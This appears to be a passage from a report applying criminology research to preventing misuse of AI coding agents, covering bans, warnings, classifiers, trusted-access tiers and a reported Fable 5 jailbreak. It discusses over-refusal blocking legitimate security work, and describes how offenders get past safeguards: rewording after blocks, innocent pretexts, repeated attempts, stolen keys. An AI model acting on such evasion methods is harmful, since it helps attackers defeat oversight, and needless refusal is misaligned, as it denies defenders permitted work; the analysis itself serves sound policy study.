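The closest well-studied comparison to usage monitoring is closed-circuit television. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 40 years of evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13 percent in areas with cameras, relative to comparison areas. The effect was largest in car parks, at about 37 percent, and cameras had no significant effect on violent crime. They worked better when operators watched them actively and when other measures accompanied them.

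The average includes many failures. *Assessing the Impact of CCTV*, a Home Office study by Gill and Spriggs (2005), evaluated 13 British camera schemes. Only two produced a statistically significant fall in crime relative to a comparison area, and other changes may explain one of those falls.

Security cameras disappoint partly because nobody acts quickly enough on what they show. In Newark, New Jersey, Piza, Caplan and colleagues (2015) ran a randomised trial in which an extra operator watched selected cameras and could send two patrol cars reserved for incidents the operator saw. Violence and disorder fell in those areas compared with areas under ordinary camera monitoring. The trial cannot separate the effect of the watching from that of the extra patrols, but a provider of AI coding agents would also need to combine monitoring with a response.

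Research on guardianship supports this. Reynald (2009), in *Guardianship in Action*, observed residential streets in The Hague and found that crime was lower where residents were at home, lower still where they watched the street, and lowest where they stepped in. Low crime may also make residents more willing to step in, so this is weaker evidence than the Newark trial.

Monitoring a coding agent seems better suited to preventing crime than most cameras are. Intrusions take planning and often last hours, so they are more like car theft than a pub fight, and the provider can respond through the same system in which it sees the offence. The benefit depends on how quickly the provider can act. A classifier that can interrupt a session resembles the Newark operator with a patrol car waiting, while a log that staff read the next morning is more like an unwatched camera.

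Records are still useful after a crime. Ashby (2017), in *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool*, examined about 250,000 crimes on British railways and found that investigators judged camera footage useful in 29 percent of them. An AI provider's logs may be more useful than footage, since they can contain the offender's instructions as well as his actions. A victim could use them to learn which files an intruder copied, and the provider could use them to find other accounts that worked on the same job.

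## Bans, warnings and legal action

A provider that suspects an account of misuse can warn the user, or slow, restrict or close the account. It can also act outside its service by telling victims, passing information to rival providers, going to the police or suing. The table shows how each response probably affects an offender's effort, risk and excuses. The entries are inferences from Clarke's techniques, not measurements.

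| Response | Effort | Risk | Excuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Little change | Shows that somebody is watching | Removes "I didn't know" |
| Slow | The job takes longer | Little change | None |
| Restrict | He needs another tool for the blocked work | A hint that he has been noticed | Some, if the provider gives a reason |
| Ban | He needs a new account | Proves he was noticed | Some, if the provider names the rule |
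| Tell victims | He has to find another way in | The victim may call the police | None |
| Share information | Starting again elsewhere is harder | Other companies may recognise him | None |
| Go to the police | Little change unless they act | The largest increase | None |
| Sue | He may lose websites or accounts | He may lose his anonymity | A public statement of the rule |

Milder responses are useful because most early flags are likely to be wrong. A warning would briefly annoy honest customers, whereas a ban could stop their work. A provider can therefore warn on weak evidence and ban only after a person has reviewed the case. During a live intrusion, it could pause the session automatically. This would delay an intruder, and an honest tester flagged by mistake would keep their account.

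If a thief is using a stolen key, the provider has to cancel it and tell its owner.

### What providers report, and what they leave out

Anthropic says it bans the accounts involved in misuse, uses what it learns to improve its safeguards, and shares findings with governments, threat intelligence partners and the public when relevant. It also added measures to catch the ShinyHunters affiliates if they came back. It banned the Chinese-speaking operators and set up extra monitoring for related activity. Its September 2026 report lists some of the network addresses, web domains and chat groups that offenders used, so that other companies can search their records for them.

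The hacking cases in that report include no prosecutions and no information on how soon banned users returned. The lack of prosecutions is understandable, since some of the offenders live in countries that are unlikely to extradite them, and criminal cases take years. The arrests connected with ShinyHunters came after the report.

The lack of data on how soon banned offenders return is a bigger gap, because a ban does little to hinder someone who is back the same afternoon. Anthropic's report suggests that many offenders prepare for bans. People running covert propaganda campaigns rotated accounts and used foreign phone numbers, and GTG-50020, the group that wanted an unreleased model, automatically switched to victims' keys as it stole them.

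A provider could probably estimate how soon banned users return, because offenders keep their habits. Some of the propaganda operators reused files of instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. After removing the account behind a Russian campaign in the Central African Republic, Anthropic built automated checks for the operators' patterns of behaviour. Checks like these could recognise a returning user whose name, card and network address are new. Providers could then publish the typical time to return, which would give outsiders more information about bans than the number of accounts closed. The checks would still miss people who returned with different habits.

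### Sharing information between providers

The novice who broke into 14 companies used both Claude and Codex, so a ban from only one would have left him with the other. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". In its reports on the hacking cases, it does not name those partners or say whether a rival closed any accounts as a result. The Central African case began with a tip from outside the industry, by INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner.

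The value of sharing depends on what providers share. An offender can change his network address in seconds, and many honest people may use the same one. Phone numbers and payment cards last longer, but they are personal data, and the card may be stolen. Malicious code and standing instructions for an agent are probably the best things to share, since they can be linked to a particular operation and contain little about anyone else.

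Sharing information about banned accounts also spreads mistakes. If every provider copied every other provider's bans, a security researcher whom one company misjudged could lose access to all the leading models. A provider that receives a tip should review the account and decide on its own evidence.

### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen keys to reach its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Sues Hackers Over Alleged Use Of Breached Azure OpenAI Services* reports that the suit targeted ten people and that Microsoft obtained a temporary restraining order allowing it to make seizures. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint*, filed in a federal court in Virginia, alleges that the defendants used the service to produce sexual images, including intimate images of celebrities made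 without their consent. Hackers use the same methods that the defendants allegedly used to get access, though the case does not involve hacking with a coding agent.

In February 2025, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* named four alleged developers of tools for a network it calls Storm-2139. The four are from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft says the network's members collected customers' credentials from public sources. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names because of pending criminal investigations, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*.

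A lawsuit can reach people whom a ban cannot, because a thief with a stolen key has no account of his own to close. Naming defendants also removes their anonymity, which probably worries someone in Britain more than someone in Iran. But a civil court cannot send anyone to prison, and the process is slow. The alleged misuse happened in July and August 2024, about half a year before Microsoft named anyone. Microsoft said it wanted to deter others as well as stop the defendants, but deterrence is hard to judge from a single case, since nobody knows how many people would otherwise have tried the same thing.

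### Experiments with warnings

Criminologists have tested warnings on real intruders by using honeypots, decoy computers built for people to break into. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) ran two randomised experiments in which only some honeypots displayed a warning once an intruder had got in. The first recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502 computers.

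The warning significantly shortened intruders' visits, but it did not make them leave at once or come back less often. It shortened repeat visits less on computers with high bandwidth, perhaps because faster machines are more valuable to intruders.

Later experiments gave less encouraging results. In *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages*, Howell, Maimon and colleagues (2017) used data from 295 honeypots at a Chinese university, which showed intruders a moral appeal, a legal threat, a vague threat or no message. Hattie Jones, one of the team, had earlier analysed the same data and found that the moral appeal reduced intruders' activity and that both threats increased it. Howell and colleagues tested whether threats made intruders check sooner for signs that someone was watching. Only one of 36 comparisons was statistically significant, fewer than the roughly two expected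 by chance.

Howell and colleagues suggest that some intruders could not read the message. Researchers who use honeypots also cannot easily tell a person from an automated program, which would not respond to a warning in any language. A provider faces a similar difficulty because an agent may work for hours while its user is asleep. The user might not see a warning in the agent's log, so the provider would have to pause the job until the user replied.

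Warnings may work better on people who are just curious. NSCR reports an experiment in which deterrent messages halved visits to a website advertising barely legal pornography. The best-known result for cybercrime comes from Britain's National Crime Agency, which bought Google search adverts from December 2017 to June 2018. Young people who searched for ways to launch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it goes offline, saw a warning that such attacks were illegal.

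*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks on British and American targets, both of which had been rising. During the advertising campaign, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 to about zero, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attacks on British targets began to grow again a few months after the adverts stopped. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

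*The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) then evaluated seven similar campaigns in six European countries, using data from the same network of honeypots. The study compared each country with neighbours that had no campaign. Five of the campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36 percent during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30 percent during one of the two Dutch campaigns.

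Moneva and Leukfeldt offer several explanations for the difference, including that British police were also visiting suspected users at home, so the adverts may not have caused the whole effect, and that the original finding may not have been robust. Their seven estimates are better evidence of what an advert does by itself than the single British success. Even so, an advert may appear weeks before an offence, or to somebody who would never have committed one. A provider can warn a user during the suspicious job, when situational prevention should work best. No published experiment seems to have tested this with a coding agent.

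### Whether a warning teaches offenders where the line is

One objection to visible warnings is that they help offenders learn what the safeguards detect. According to ChannelE2E, the lawsuit against the Storm-2139 defendants claims that they used software to work out which phrases Microsoft and OpenAI flagged. The novice whose logs OALABS recovered reworded his requests after a block. A warning can also alert a spy or an extortionist, giving him time to delete evidence while the provider is still trying to identify his victims.

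Warnings can also give people the idea of committing an offence. Howell and colleagues cite research by the criminologist Peter Grabosky suggesting that signs about pickpockets can encourage pickpocketing. A notice that a model can be used to break into networks might similarly encourage a bored student to try it.

The case for warnings is that many people who test the limits are curious, and some do not realise they are breaking the law. Collier and colleagues attribute the British result to adverts that undermined a widespread belief among users that buying attacks was harmless and more or less legal. This argument does not apply to people who know they are committing a crime, such as someone who has just written a ransom note.

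A provider can reduce the conflict by telling a user that the job looks like unauthorised access, that this is a crime, and that it keeps records, without saying which command raised the alarm. A determined offender would learn a little from this warning, but he already learns something from every refusal. For suspected spies and organised extortion, the provider may do better to skip the warning, identify the victims quickly and then close all the accounts it can find at once. A long delay would let the theft continue.

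### Takedowns of services that sell attacks

The closest evidence on cutting off access comes from police action against booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Collier and colleagues estimated weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for underlying growth and time of year. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger international campaign that began in December 2022. Police seized 49 web domains in the first wave and 13 in a second wave five months later.

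| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | Down 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS (December 2017) | Down 24% | 3 weeks |
| Seizure of Webstresser, the largest booter (April 2018) | Down 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the attack software Mirai, and other events (October 2018) | Down 40% | 8 weeks |
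| FBI seizes 15 domains (December 2018) | Down 32% | 10 weeks |
| First wave of seizures (December 2022) | Down 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| Second wave of seizures (May 2023) | No clear change | – |

Collier and colleagues looked for unusual falls in the data and then matched them to events in the news, a method that can make a coincidence look like a cause. They concluded that court cases do not reliably reduce attacks, because other sentencings had no visible effect. The figures for individual countries give some support to the view that the events affected attacks. After Dutch police led the action against Webstresser, for example, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 percent, apparently in revenge. Vu and colleagues warn that their estimate for the first wave may be too high, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway.

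Many of the sites that police closed soon returned. In the first wave, 25 of 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 closed in the second wave came back, typically within two days, and nine of them had also been closed in the first. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found a similarly quick return after the FBI's action in 2018.

The first-wave sites that came back received 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than before. But total attacks recovered within about six weeks, which suggests that customers found new services or other methods.

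### What carries over to AI accounts

A takedown shuts a service for everyone, whereas a ban on an AI account removes one customer, who can return under another name. The takedown results apply more directly to resellers of stolen AI access, who, like booter operators, sell cheap subscriptions through websites and chat channels and can reopen under a new name. Closing a reseller's shop would probably reduce its trade for a few weeks, and for longer if many shops closed together.

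The effect of police action seems to have depended on the size of the market and the share that police removed. The FBI's action in 2018 closed two of the three largest booters, and its effect lasted 10 weeks. The two largest booters in 2022, which reported more than half of all attacks, survived both waves. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 percent of the customers who had paid vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Many booter customers were young gamers who gave up when they met a small obstacle. Casual buyers of cheap AI access may also give up, but extortion crews probably won't.

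Making booters harder to find also helped. Closing the HackForums section, where newcomers found and compared services, had the longest-lasting effect in the table, although it did not shut any booter down. The equivalent for AI would be persuading forums and messaging companies to remove adverts for stolen access, which would also be cheaper than a lawsuit.

Repeating the seizures had mixed results. The second wave barely affected attacks, perhaps because the operators who remained were more committed and better prepared. But Vu and colleagues also found that forum users were more afraid of arrest than they had been five years earlier, and one operator told his customers that the income was "risky and unsustainable". Providers would probably do better to ban offenders as they find them, because occasional large purges give the remaining offenders time to stock up on spare accounts.

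A provider's clearest advantage over the police is that it can make punishment more certain. It needs no warrant or foreign cooperation to close an account, and it can act against every offender it identifies. By contrast, the four-year gap between the two main police campaigns against booters gave operators little reason to expect another. However, a ban is a light penalty, and it is certain only for the offenders a provider detects.

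## Limiting what each user can do with the model

Capability gating withholds some of a model's abilities, such as breaking into networks, from almost all users in advance. The provider then unlocks them for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. A ban removes one person's access to the whole model after the provider has caught them misusing it.

### Refusals, classifiers and trusted access

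Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding it for declining them, until it also declines similar requests it has not met before. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives stealing credentials as an example of what its models should refuse. Trained refusal needs no extra software and can take the whole conversation into account. But the model cannot verify what users say about who they are, and the developer cannot turn off trained refusals for one customer. To let a penetration tester do more, the developer has to train a more permissive version of the model.

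A classifier is separate from the model, so a provider can tighten it quickly or turn it off for a single account. It reads each request before the model answers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifier on Anthropic's strongest public models also checks everything else the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block. If the classifier finds something forbidden, it stops the answer, sometimes partway through. The provider then shows a refusal or passes the request to a less capable model, which is called fallback. Fallback gives an honest user a usable answer without giving an offender more help than the weaker model would.

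The provider has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier acts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Someone who finds a small gap in the classifier then tends to get help only with a request in that margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. A wider margin stops more offenders but also interrupts more honest programmers.

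Trusted access relaxes the safeguards for users the provider has checked. A user applies, proves who they are, describes their work and promises to test only systems they own or have permission to test. The provider then turns off some classifiers for that account or lets it use a more permissive model. The provider knows who the user is, but doesn't know whether the owner of a given target has agreed to the test.

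### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a new and more capable class, to only about 40 organisations. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws too dangerous for a wide release. On 9 June, Anthropic released the successor as two products built on the same model. Anybody could use Fable 5, which had classifiers for hacking, biology and attempts to copy the model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, with the hacking safeguards lifted, to the organisations that already had the preview.

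Version 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, keeps this split. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), Fable's classifiers block high-risk security work such as penetration testing and writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in). Blocked hacking requests fall back to Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model with its own safeguards. Fable can still help with routine security tasks, though Anthropic warns users to expect a high rate of fallback. The user sees a notice when this happens, and the rest of the conversation stays with Opus unless the user switches back. If the user has turned fallback off, a block pauses the conversation instead. Developers using Fable through the API have to set up fallback themselves.

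If Anthropic blocks an answer partway through, the user pays for the work done up to that point, whatever the subject. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It charges for these early blocks only in the categories with the fewest false alarms, which do not include hacking. The hacking classifier therefore seems to raise more false alarms than the others, which fits the difficulty of telling security testers from criminals.

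Organisations can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Large business customers outside the programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, watches for changes and tracks repairs. This gives them the model's ability to find flaws, but not an agent that will follow any instruction. An offender could presumably still use it to scan somebody else's code, but would have to carry out the break-in some other way.

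The gap between Mythos and Anthropic's ordinary models is smaller than the difference in access suggests. In a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3 percent. Finding a known flaw is easier than running an attack, so the test may understate the gap, but the result helps explain why Anthropic limits Opus too. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, security teams must apply to use the advanced hacking abilities of Opus 5.5 and even of Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model.

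### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and a limited set of organisations could get more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with extra tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Users in the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

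The table shows the tiers as OpenAI described them in November.

| Access | Who can have it | Models with relaxed safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | None | Writing and reviewing secure code |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Sorting and fixing flaws, analysing malware, responding to break-ins |
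| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | The Blue models, stronger ones such as Astra, and GPT-5.6 Cyber | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Red with separate approval | Some Red organisations | GPT-6 Cyber as well | The same |

Blue does not relax the safeguards on OpenAI's strongest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI delayed the first Astra model in August because it reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI says it is working on relaxing Astra's safeguards for Blue customers.

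OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how its models answer the same requests at different levels of access. When a user asks for a working demonstration of a flaw that is already public, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers tools for checking whether a system has the flaw. With trusted access, the same model writes the demonstration and tries it on a practice server. When the user then asks to run it against a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses even with trusted access, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool to do so and tests it on the practice server. The request doesn't show who owns the website, so at the top level of access OpenAI relies on having checked the user beforehand.

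OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures the difference. The company wrote a set of advanced requests, including some about bypassing logins and gaining extra privileges on a system, and counted how many each model would carry out.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
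| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue hardly changed the result because it removes the classifiers but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Nearly all of the extra help came from models that OpenAI had trained differently. An offender who lied his way into Blue would still have been refused almost every request of this kind, while one who got into Red would have been refused only about one in 20. The test measures how often the models agreed to help, not whether their answers worked, and OpenAI both wrote and ran it.

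Most of the protection at the top tier must therefore come from vetting and account security. An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, which makes the account harder to steal. Organisations using GPT-6 Cyber through the API must connect from approved network addresses, so a thief who copied their key could not use it from his own computer. The relaxed safeguards also stay off until someone turns them on, and customers may not pass their access on to others.

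OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, for example by testing only the servers on a list. This should keep an agent from accidentally entering someone else's network, but it doesn't stop a user from listing servers they don't have permission to test.

### Tests of whether the limits hold

The most thorough independent test of refusals in this area comes from the British government's AI Security Institute. For *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user seeks help with a romance scam, the impersonation of a company's chief executive, or identity theft. Police and policy specialists checked that the scenarios were realistic. Each conversation had twelve fixed prompts, two for each of six stages, from planning to avoiding detection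 and scaling up. In one version the user said he wanted to commit a crime, and in the other he asked for the same information under an innocent pretext, such as preparing a talk on security.

The team ran 20,088 such prompts on 14 models and had another model grade the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 6 (a tool that needs almost no human direction). For practical usefulness, about 88.5 percent of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic advice. Only 5.6 percent reached 4, the level at which a criminal could use the material as it stood. Two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed reached that level 22.5 percent of the time. Safety training thus made a large difference, but a person with access to a model's parameters could remove it.

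The innocent pretext raised the average usefulness score by 0.86 points. The effect was largest for identity theft, which had the most technical prompts. Models refused almost everything when the user admitted his purpose but became noticeably more helpful when he called it security research. Offenders in the recovered logs likewise mostly claimed to be authorised testers. General-purpose instructions meant to switch off the safeguards, including publicly available ones, had no measurable effect.

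Mai and colleagues also varied the offender's skill and found that it made little difference to the answers. Refusals depend mainly on the request rather than the user, a limitation that trusted access tries to fix. Refusals were also inconsistent. Given the same prompt twice, one model refused one time because the earlier questions pointed to bad intent and supplied technical details the other time. Someone who asks again may therefore get help that the model first refused.

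These results cover text answers from models released in 2024 and 2025, only one of which could search the web, so they provide little evidence about what a coding agent could do for an offender now. The study also relied on specialists to estimate what someone could find using only a search engine, instead of testing a group of people who did so.

Anthropic reported stronger results for the classifiers on Fable 5. They stopped the model from making any progress on the company's hacking tests, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. An outside partner sent Fable harmful single requests, and it complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and did not find one. However, the AI Security Institute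 made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. This is arguably the most informative result, because an offender could spend months trying.

Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but this description includes no figure to compare with the British finding. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reports that outside specialists disagreed from the start and that some warned the guardrails might not be enough.

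### The flaw in Fable 5

Fable 5 had been public for only a few days when a way around its safeguards led to a political crisis. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After their report reached the White House, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

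Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small, older Anthropic model.

This comparison matters because gating Fable is meant to withhold what offenders cannot easily get elsewhere. If a small older model can do the task, an offender who tricks Fable into doing it gains nothing. The flaw is then more like a shop selling a teenager a can of paint that the shop next door sells to everybody. The result also makes the repair look less important, because a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities if its own safeguards allowed it.

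The government could reasonably reply that Amazon's method got past a safeguard, and that on the day the report arrived nobody could be sure the method would fail on harder tasks, where Fable was well ahead of its rivals. Knowing that weaker models could do these particular tasks does not settle that question. Anthropic answers that the method opened up only routine defensive work and never exposed what is special about Mythos. It worked through the evidence with Amazon and the government before reaching this view, but it was assessing its own product and had a strong commercial interest in the result.

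Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. But an offender can try many times. For example, if each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A high blocking rate therefore protects best when the provider also notices people who keep trying. The 99 percent figure also covers only the reported technique, not methods that nobody has reported.

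The episode showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. The Amazon method would presumably score very low on the first criterion. Such a scale could spare a provider from suspending a model over a minor flaw, provided the government accepts the score.

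### Whether the safeguards kept hackers off Fable

None of the hacking operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report used Fable or Mythos. This would be the best available evidence that gating works outside a laboratory if the safeguards were the reason, but there are several other possible reasons.

Time is one of them, because Fable was public for only four days in June and then for July and August, about 66 of the 274 days the report covers. The French-speaking activist's month of using stolen keys, for instance, ended before Fable's release. Anthropic also needs time to find and investigate an operation, so the report, published in September, may not include some misuse from July and August.

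Offenders could also use Opus, which Anthropic kept selling throughout. The intruders in the report got into company networks through stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and Opus was good enough for that. They would have had little reason to pay more for a model whose safeguards detect hacking and switch the work back to Opus anyway. If this explanation is right, the safeguards affected offenders' choices but prevented little crime.

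One piece of evidence that offenders wanted more than they had is that the group GTG-50020 tried to reach an unreleased Claude model. It probably failed because the customers whose keys it stole did not have access to that model. This supports limiting who can reach a model, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but it is not evidence about Fable's classifiers.

Anthropic's finding is therefore compatible with effective safeguards but is only weak evidence that they work. Anthropic could strengthen the evidence by publishing how many of the accounts it banned for hacking had first tried Fable, been blocked and gone back to Opus. It probably has the data, at least for the last few weeks before each ban.

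### What happened when governments restricted other tools

Criminologists and economists have studied tool control more closely in the drug trade, where governments restrict the chemicals that producers need. In *The War on Drugs* (2009), Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia examined what happened in 1995 after American officials shut down two companies that appear to have supplied more than half of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine in the country. The price of the drug tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent, and hospital admissions linked to amphetamines halved. They found no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

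The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months, as producers found other sources.

American states later restricted the sale of cold medicines that small producers used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg, in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2014), estimated that these rules cut the number of laboratories in a state by 36 percent but found little change in how much of the drug people used. Large producers, who got their chemicals elsewhere, probably made most of it. American buyers of these medicines now have to show identification and sign a record, and can buy only a limited quantity, which is close to trusted access.

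These studies suggest that a restriction works best when a few suppliers control most of the supply, and only for as long as offenders lack another source. A handful of companies run the strongest AI models, so a joint restriction could affect most offenders at once, but the 1995 result suggests that the benefit might last months rather than years. The cold medicine rules shut down amateurs but left most of the trade intact, and refusals may well have a similar effect, stopping novices who give up easily more often than organised groups.

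Restricting a model differs from restricting the chemicals used to make drugs in two ways. Drug producers use up their chemicals and have to keep buying more, so a new restriction affects them at the next purchase, but an offender who has obtained a working tool from a model can keep and share it even if the model is later restricted. However, a provider can watch its model being used and close a gap within days, while a chemical supplier cannot see what its customers make.

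### What gating costs honest users

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that fallback occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That average includes people who use Fable to write reports or plan holidays, so it can hide a much higher rate among people doing security work. For example, if 3 percent of sessions involved security work and the classifiers rerouted all of them, the average could still be below 5 percent. The classifier that fixed the Amazon flaw then made things worse for ordinary programmers by flagging more harmless requests during coding and debugging.

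Version 5.2 reversed some of this. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60 percent fewer hacking blocks than with version 5.1, and the company considers the safeguards equally robust. If that is right and people were making similar requests, more than half of the earlier hacking blocks were unnecessary. Providers that set a wide safety margin at launch should therefore expect to be able to narrow it later, as Anthropic did after five months.

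Blocks are especially disruptive in long agent jobs, because a single one can move the rest of the work to a weaker model. If a programmer asks an agent to tidy up a login system, for example, a passage in an old file could trip the classifier halfway through. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how several outside organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or sent them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 percent. Safeguards that block independent testers make it harder to check a company's statements about its model.

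Refusals hinder security staff most. Axios reported that many of them met high refusal rates across the leading models in the summer of 2026. Even approved researchers complained to OpenAI of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refused more than two in five of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. A defender whose request is refused may fix a flaw late or not at all, and nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. After a refusal, an honest tester usually has little to add because he has already told the truth, whereas an offender can lie about his purpose.

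Trusted access is supposed to solve this, but it favours large and well-connected organisations. When the government first allowed Mythos 5 to return in June, the model went to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Defenders in other countries had to wait. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, so freelance testers have to use Blue, which barely helps with the advanced requests that penetration testing involves.

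OpenAI says it is neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and it wants to use objective criteria such as identity checks. Its current rules are less neutral, because it also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. That standard favors a security company with thousands of clients over a town hospital with one IT manager. The hospital needs someone to find its security flaws and has no use for a model that writes exploits, so a product such as Claude Security would probably suit it better. So far, though, Anthropic offers Mythos in that form to Enterprise customers, and a small hospital may not be one.

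Vetting can also give access to people who will misuse the model. Approval usually covers an organisation, and the organisation decides which employees use the model. One of the students in the Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic caught had been an intern at a security company, and a check on his employer would not have revealed what he did outside work. Providers therefore have good reason to monitor approved accounts more closely than ordinary ones, even though their owners have passed more checks.

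## Making targets harder to attack

Unlike the other three levers, target hardening also hinders offenders who don't use a provider's model. But a provider doesn't own most of the programs and computers it wants to protect. It can find flaws, write fixes and give the people who maintain those systems access to its models. Somebody else has to accept each fix, and thousands of other people may then have to install it.

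### A head start for defenders

A provider that holds back a powerful model can let defenders use it before offenders get anything similar. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that build or run widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical.

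Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity.

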